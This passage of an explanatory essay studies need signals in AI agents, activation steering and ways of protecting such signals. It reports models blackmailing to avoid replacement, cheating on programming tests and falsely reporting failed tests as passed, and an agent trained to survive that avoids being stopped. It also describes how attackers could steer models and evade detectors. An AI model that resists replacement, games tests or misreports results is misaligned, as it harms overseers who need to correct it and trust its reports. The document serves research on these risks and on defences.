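| Myopic reward | Those the person holds at that step, with no thought for later steps | The system is less capable and can still do harm that shows up later |
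| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold; all must find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Multiplying outcomes by the current need weight is an example of real-time reward. When the robot accepted a loss of 3 to double its need weight, it did to itself what the system did to Bob.

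Judging by the initial values doesn't always remove the reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and find that he hates it. The assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there if it judges by his initial values. A robot could face something similar if driving fast brought more deliveries but ran down its battery. It should drive fast according to this morning's weights, even if it then spends the afternoon with needs it can't meet.

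The last and most cautious option lets the system influence the person only if every version of that person would accept the result. Bob's two sets of values disagree so sharply that the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between being very cautious and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The mathematics alone can't determine whether influencing future wants is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same numbers and make the influence seem desirable. Someone who takes a GLP-1 drug to reduce their appetite and someone who takes up an addictive drug both change what they will want later, but we judge the two cases differently because of facts the numbers don't include.

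A robot is an easier case in one respect, because its designers can choose a standard, such as parcels delivered in a day, without overriding anybody's right to decide what matters to them. But if they make the robot pursue that standard directly, it will have a reason to resist any setting of its dial that reduces deliveries. It would be safer for them to use the standard only to check how the robot behaves when its needs change.

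Another approach limits how much influence a system has, without deciding which values are right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total, with both shifts measured against a baseline. Designers could similarly cap how far a robot may move its own need weights. They would still have to choose the baseline, which is difficult when nearly everything the robot does uses some of its battery.

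### Planning less far ahead

Shortening the agent's planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, removes some of these incentives. Suppose the robot receives 1 unit of charge per step and can permanently double its charging weight by giving up 3 units of reward. Ignoring discounting, it gains from the change only if it looks more than three steps ahead. Likewise, the system gains from exposing Bob to conspiracy theories only if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in a simple class of problems where there are two sets of values and the person cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the new values bring more reward per step on average than the person could ever get under the old ones, a system that looks far enough ahead will always change the person's values.

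A short horizon also stops an agent from carrying out any plan that takes more steps than it can foresee. But it can also hide the drawbacks of influence. Clickbait brings a recommender system more clicks today but makes users trust it less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. For the same reason, an agent that looked only one step ahead wouldn't warm itself before a cold spell. It would still reset its needs if it could, because the reward for doing so arrives immediately.

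An agent that judges the future by its present values has no reason to raise a weight for its own sake, however far ahead it looks. The robot offered a doubled weight in exchange for 3 would value the deal at 5 − 3 = 2, because it would still count each unit of charge as worth 1. It would refuse, since keeping its present weight is worth 5.

A change-ignoring agent would also refuse that deal, but it might still change itself through indifference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports this risk from a 2016 analysis by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. For example, the agent would take an aisle that offered 5.1 units of charge even if that also doubled its weight.

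Change-ignoring planning can also remove useful foresight. Suppose a robot passes a charger that offers 4 units of charge, and stopping would reduce its reward by 1. Its charging weight is 0.1, so it values the charge at only 0.4 and drives on. An hour later its weight is 1 and the charger is further away, so reaching it reduces the reward by 3 and the robot nets 1. Stopping earlier would have netted 3 by that later weight. The robot would still have stopped if it had foreseen running out of power during a delivery, because that loss counts under its present weights. But it does not prepare for needs that matter only through its reward.

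Keramati and Gutkin make a similar criticism of the incentive salience model, in which the body's current state scales a cue's learned value. When the rats in the alcohol experiment noticed the cue, their temperature was still normal. A model that uses only the current need therefore can't explain why they would start warming up.

### What trained agents have done

One of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations gave agents direct control of their own needs. Each agent started 30 units from its set point, could move its internal state up or down by one unit at every step, and received homeostatic reward. At first the agents knew nothing and moved at random. On average they drifted to the set point, and none of 100,000 agents got more than 61 units away from it in 1,500 steps. As the formula predicts, they did not learn to increase their own needs.

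The bicycle agent and Metoyer's fixed bonus support the prediction for rewards that count only relief. None of these experiments let an agent give something up to increase the weight on a reward, so the mice provide the closest test of that case.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained an agent that sets its own need weights. They began with a network that had learned to act on any mix of two weights, one for achievement and one for energy. They froze this network and trained a second one to choose the weights at every step, with the sole training objective of keeping the agent alive as long as possible.

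The agent played on a 3-by-3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It started with 6 units of energy, and every action used one. Collecting fruit counted as achievement, and collecting a battery restored its energy. The agent could also ask for help, which ended the game.

| How the agent got its weights | Average steps survived | Games in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Second network chose them | 14.97 | 64% |
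| Hand-written rule based on batteries left | 14.53 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 100% |
| No weights; trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 3% |

The second network learned to change the weights sensibly. It put nearly all the weight on energy in more than half of the situations it met. No batteries were left to collect in 93.3% of the cases where it put nearly all the weight on achievement.

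The second network's reward doesn't include the weights, so raising a weight increases that reward only if the resulting behaviour helps the agent survive. This removes the reason to inflate a need. But it also prevents the operator from controlling the weights, since the second network would replace any new setting at the next step.

Survival is an awkward goal for an agent that people may need to stop. The agent trained directly to survive almost never asked for help, because asking would end the game. The contrast with the other agents is partly due to the game's rules. Running out of energy carried a penalty of 10 in achievement, so those agents had a reason to ask for help before they ran out.

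An agent with all its weight on energy had a different reason to ask for help. Every action reduced its energy reward by one unit, so once it had collected the batteries, continuing could only lower its total. It asked for help in almost every game and lasted about 12 steps.

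## Who else could move the signal, and could the agent tell?

An operator, a dishonest employee, an outside attacker or a faulty sensor could move an agent's need signal, and the agent can't tell which one did from the signal's value alone. Language models, the closest existing case, sometimes notice that researchers have altered their internal state, but they can't tell from this alone whether the change is legitimate. Designers therefore have to place protections for the signal outside the agent, and most of these also make legitimate correction slower or narrower.

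### Two ways to reach the signal

Someone can write a new number to the signal, or change the conditions it measures. The drugs that gave rats a sudden appetite for salt did some of each. In the warehouse, the possibilities look like this:

| Who or what moves the signal | By writing to the signal | Through the conditions it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Turns the dial that sets the charging weight | Assigns longer routes, which drain the battery |
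| Insider | Turns the same dial for a purpose the company hasn't approved | Unplugs the charger |
| Outside attacker | Needs a stolen password or a software flaw | Blocks the way to the charger or places fake orders |
| Faulty sensor | Sends a wrong reading to the signal | Misreads the battery in unusual heat or cold |

Changing the conditions a signal measures usually takes less access than changing the signal itself. A thief who wants the robot out of an aisle needs no password if he can keep it from charging until its battery runs low and it has to leave to recharge. The gauge is correct, so a check for false readings would find nothing wrong.

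An insider is hard to stop for a different reason. The supervisor's assistant may be allowed to turn the dial on most days, and the robot can't tell that today he is doing it for a friend who wants to steal something. A broken gauge is often easier to catch, because nobody has chosen its errors to look plausible. For example, if a gauge shows the battery falling from 90% to 5% in one second, the reading must be wrong.

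### Why the value isn't enough

Suppose the robot's charging weight changes to 0.8, and the robot has to decide whether the supervisor or an attacker changed it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of an attacker after seeing 0.8 = odds before × (chance that an attacker picks 0.8 ÷ chance that the supervisor picks 0.8)

Suppose attackers make one in every 1,000 changes to the signal, and the supervisor chooses 0.8 for one in ten of hers. If attackers always choose 0.8, seeing that value makes the odds that an attacker made the change ten times higher, but the chance is still only about 1%. If attackers instead chose each value as often as the supervisor does, seeing the value wouldn't change the odds.

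The robot can infer more about who changed the signal when the new value is unusual. If the supervisor picked 1.0 only once in 10,000 changes and a careless attacker always picked it, the chance that a change to 1.0 came from an attacker would be about 91%. But a robot that refused unusual settings would also refuse the supervisor in an emergency, when she is most likely to need one.

Better evidence of who changed the signal has to come from something other than the number itself, such as which device sent it and who had logged in. The agent also needs a reason to act on that evidence. A change-ignoring agent, for example, has no reason to resist a change, whoever makes it.

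### Steering a language model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms step by step to produce the next word. In activation steering, someone adds a chosen list of numbers to these activations while the model runs. This pushes the output towards a concept or mood without retraining the model.

Adding numbers to a model's activations resembles adjusting a need signal, since the change takes effect at once and stops when the person stops adding them. Access is also similar. People who run a model on their own computers can change its activations directly, while someone who only sends messages to a company's model can change only its input.

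The comparison has limits. Designers would build a need signal into an agent as a control, whereas researchers find a model's internal directions after training and test what they do. A need signal also lasts from one step to the next, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found no such lasting emotional state in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its emotion directions represent the emotion relevant at that point in the text, so when the model writes a story they may track a character's feelings. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, which may partly substitute for a lasting state.

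*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that these directions change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Steering is therefore good evidence about whether a model can notice or resist interference, but weaker evidence about how well a purpose-built need signal would work.

### "Desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction, or vector, per emotion.

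To see whether these vectors affected the model's preferences, they asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 means that an activity that had been level with another would be chosen over it about 77% of the time. This is the study's closest match to revaluation, because the activity became more attractive without any retraining.

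Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes how steering affected harmful behaviour. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this one. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of the model. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

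Strengthening an emotion didn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. An operator who had tested a setting at moderate strength couldn't safely assume that doubling it would just double the effect.

Another test gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Again, "desperate" increased cheating and "calm" reduced it. When the researchers took "calm" away, the model's text filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A supervisor who read only that reasoning could miss the change.

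### Moving the signal with bad news

A model's activations can be changed without editing them directly. Anthropic found that the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt at a programming task, and also when the model detected that it was running out of its token budget.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested whether reports of failure move an internal signal in three openly available models. They built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

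An attacker who can only send tasks to a model could therefore raise this signal by sending tasks that keep failing. The signal would still be accurate, just as a robot's battery reading is accurate after someone deliberately drains the battery.

The researchers also steered one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on two programming tasks with contradictory tests. They added or subtracted each direction at a quarter of the typical size of the model's activations.

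| Direction | Cheating on the first task, before and after subtracting it | Cheating on the second task, before and after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperation | 97% → 64% | 41% → 83% |
| Task badness | 97% → 39% | 41% → 87% |

At this strength, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. Subtracting task badness made it keep trying honest fixes for longer, and adding it made the model give up on them sooner. A need signal should work in roughly this way, changing what the agent does about a situation without changing what it believes.

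Subtracting twice as much task badness ended the cheating, but it also damaged the model's grasp of the facts. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a message that the test had failed. This setting would look like the best one if cheating were the only thing measured.

These pushes were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a model cheated, so repeated failure probably explains only part of the cheating. The results varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked on one task but not on another whose instructions didn't make clear what counted as cheating.

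### Can a model notice the change?

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

Small models can appear to detect an injected thought when they haven't. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and also asked it questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Steering pushed the model towards "yes" on those questions too, and this general shift towards "yes" entirely explained why it was more likely to report an injected thought.

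A larger model might detect that something is odd without being able to tell that its activations have been altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by leaving the activations alone and writing in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had seemed able to detect changes to their activations, but they often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly answered that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

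Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack self-knowledge, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two apart. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) had already trained seven models to report steering and name the injected concept. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, up from 7.9% before training. It named the concept in 71.2% of these injections and raised no false alarms.

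The skill was narrow, though. When the researchers tested one trained model, Gemma 2 9B, on vectors they had built by other methods, it detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training examples, but only 1–9% of those that pointed elsewhere. It also missed nearly all very weak injections. An attacker who knew how designers had trained a detector could try to evade it.

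Training models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Rivera and Africa tried to steer five models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. Steering worked more often after the detection training in every model, and in Gemma 2 9B the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a weakened version of the training recovered some of the loss while preserving detection.

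Even if a robot could detect every turn of the dial, it couldn't tell from that alone whether the person who turned it was allowed to, which is the most important question.

### Models that recover from steering

Some models resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

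A response counted as a recovery if the model openly started again and gave a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of its steered responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic raised Llama's recovery rate to 14.8%.

The model seems to have detected mainly its own off-topic text, not the steering. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy continue an answer that began off topic. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. However, after the steered model corrected itself, the on-topic text it had just written didn't fully explain how well it stayed on topic, so something else may also have helped it resist the steering.

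If strange text triggers recovery, the model will probably miss steering that leaves its text looking normal, as steering with "desperate" sometimes did. Recovery also doesn't depend on who is steering or why, so a model that resists an attacker's vector may also resist one that its developers added to make it more honest. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that stronger resistance could protect a model from hostile steering but could equally interfere with helpful steering. A need signal involves the same trade-off, since the change-anticipating agent resists its supervisor as strongly as it resists a thief.

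Even well-meant steering can have side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering can weaken a model's safety training, or sometimes strengthen it.

### Checking who sent the change

Designers could require every change to the dial to carry a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. A small program outside the agent would check the signature before passing on the new weight. The agent then wouldn't need to judge the sender, and an attacker couldn't get a change accepted by persuading the agent.

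Language models that receive instructions as ordinary text have to do more of this judging themselves. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. That is sensible, but a sufficiently suspicious model could ignore a real message from Anthropic.

Requiring a signature has a similar drawback. If the supervisor loses her key, or the only keyholder is asleep when the robot starts behaving dangerously, nobody can correct it in time. Giving out more keys reduces this risk but means more people could misuse one. Requiring two people to approve each change would make it harder for an insider to act alone, but it would add delay. A signature requirement also doesn't protect against someone who blocks the charger.

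### Limits, sensors and logs

The steering experiments give some support for limiting the signal's range. A moderate push reduced cheating, but a stronger one left the model unable to recognise its own failures. A designer could similarly restrict a robot's weights to values that engineers have tested. The operator then could not use an extreme setting, even when an unforeseen situation called for one.

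Limiting how fast the signal can change gives people time to notice an attack. Suppose the charging weight starts at 0.2 and can move by at most 0.05 per minute. The robot at the junction changes direction once the weight passes about 0.53, so an attacker would have to wait about seven minutes, but so would the supervisor trying to clear the aisle. A patient attacker could also make small changes over several days, each too small to attract attention.

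Independent sensors work best against faults and forged readings. If three battery gauges read 70%, 68% and 5%, a robot that uses the middle reading will ignore the broken one, and an attacker would have to alter two gauges to fool it. Extreme cold might still skew all three readings in the same way.

Sensors can't check an operator's instruction, however. If the supervisor turns up the charging weight on a robot with a full battery, the gauges will still show no need to charge. A robot that rejected any weight its gauges didn't support would reject her correction as a forgery. Designers could avoid this by keeping the measured need and the operator's setting as separate inputs, and using sensors to check the need and signatures to check the setting.

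A log of every change helps people find and repair the damage from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. It may also deter an insider, provided that neither the insider nor the agent can edit it. Restoring the signal's old value might not be enough, because the effects of tampering may outlast it. Mice, for example, kept some of their extra appetite after artificial hunger had ended. If engineers can tell from the log when an attack began, they can discard whatever the agent has learned since then. Logging barely slows a legitimate correction, though somebody has to read the log.

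A log also records how the signal has moved, which can be more informative than its current level. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that 73% of Qwen's honest runs at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. A recent rise was a better warning. When a cheating run was compared with an honest one, the cheating run had the larger rise about 77% of the time.

### A signal that can only add caution

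Another defence is to let the signal move the agent only towards caution. Anyone can press an escalator's emergency stop, for example, but only staff with a key can start the escalator again. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause, even if Claude disagrees, because doing nothing is rarely harmful and being able to stop the model is an important safety mechanism.

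**Illustration.** Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between three options on each trip. A fast route through the packing area delivers 10 units but carries 20 units of risk to the people working there. A slow route delivers 6 units with 1 unit of risk. Parking delivers nothing and carries no risk. The robot picks the option with the highest value of

deliveries − c × risk

where c is its caution weight, normally 2. The fast route is then worth −30, the slow route 4 and parking 0, so the robot takes the slow route. It switches to the fast route if c falls below about 0.21, and parks if c rises above 6. With a two-way signal, people can set c to any value from 0 upwards. With a caution-only signal, the robot rejects any setting below 2.

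| Who changes the signal, and why | Requested c | Two-way signal | Caution-only signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wants the floor clear | 7 | parks | parks |
| Supervisor wants faster work while the packing area is empty | 0.1 | fast route | slow route |
| Attacker wants a collision | 0 | fast route | slow route |
| Attacker wants to halt deliveries | 7 | parks | parks |

The caution-only signal prevents the attacker from sending the robot at speed through a crowded packing area. The worst he can do with it is stop the robot, a loss of 4 by the normal weight, compared with 34 for the fast route. But the supervisor can't use the signal to speed up the robot at night. With c at 0.1, the fast route would have been worth 8 and the slow route 5.9, so she loses 2.1 on every such trip.

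Even if every attacker settles for stopping the robot instead, the caution-only signal reduces the loss from each hijacked trip by 30. It is therefore the better choice if there is more than about one hijacked trip for every 14 trips the supervisor would have sped up. This result depends on the risks, and a robot that worked only in empty buildings would gain little from the restriction.

A stoppage can itself do serious harm. Someone could hold a warehouse to ransom by repeatedly parking its robots, and it may not be safe to stop a robot that is carrying urgent medicine. People also need a way to lower c back to 2 afterwards. This reset needs stronger protection than the signal, because anyone who could use it could cancel the supervisor's request for caution.

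Designers also have to know which direction is the cautious one. This is clear for the robot, because they defined c as the weight on risk. It is much less clear for a language model. Adding "calm" reduced blackmail, but reducing "nervous" increased it, and removing too much task badness led a model to report failed tests as passed. Even a dial that operators could turn only towards "calmer" could, if turned too far, hide the failures they most need to hear about.
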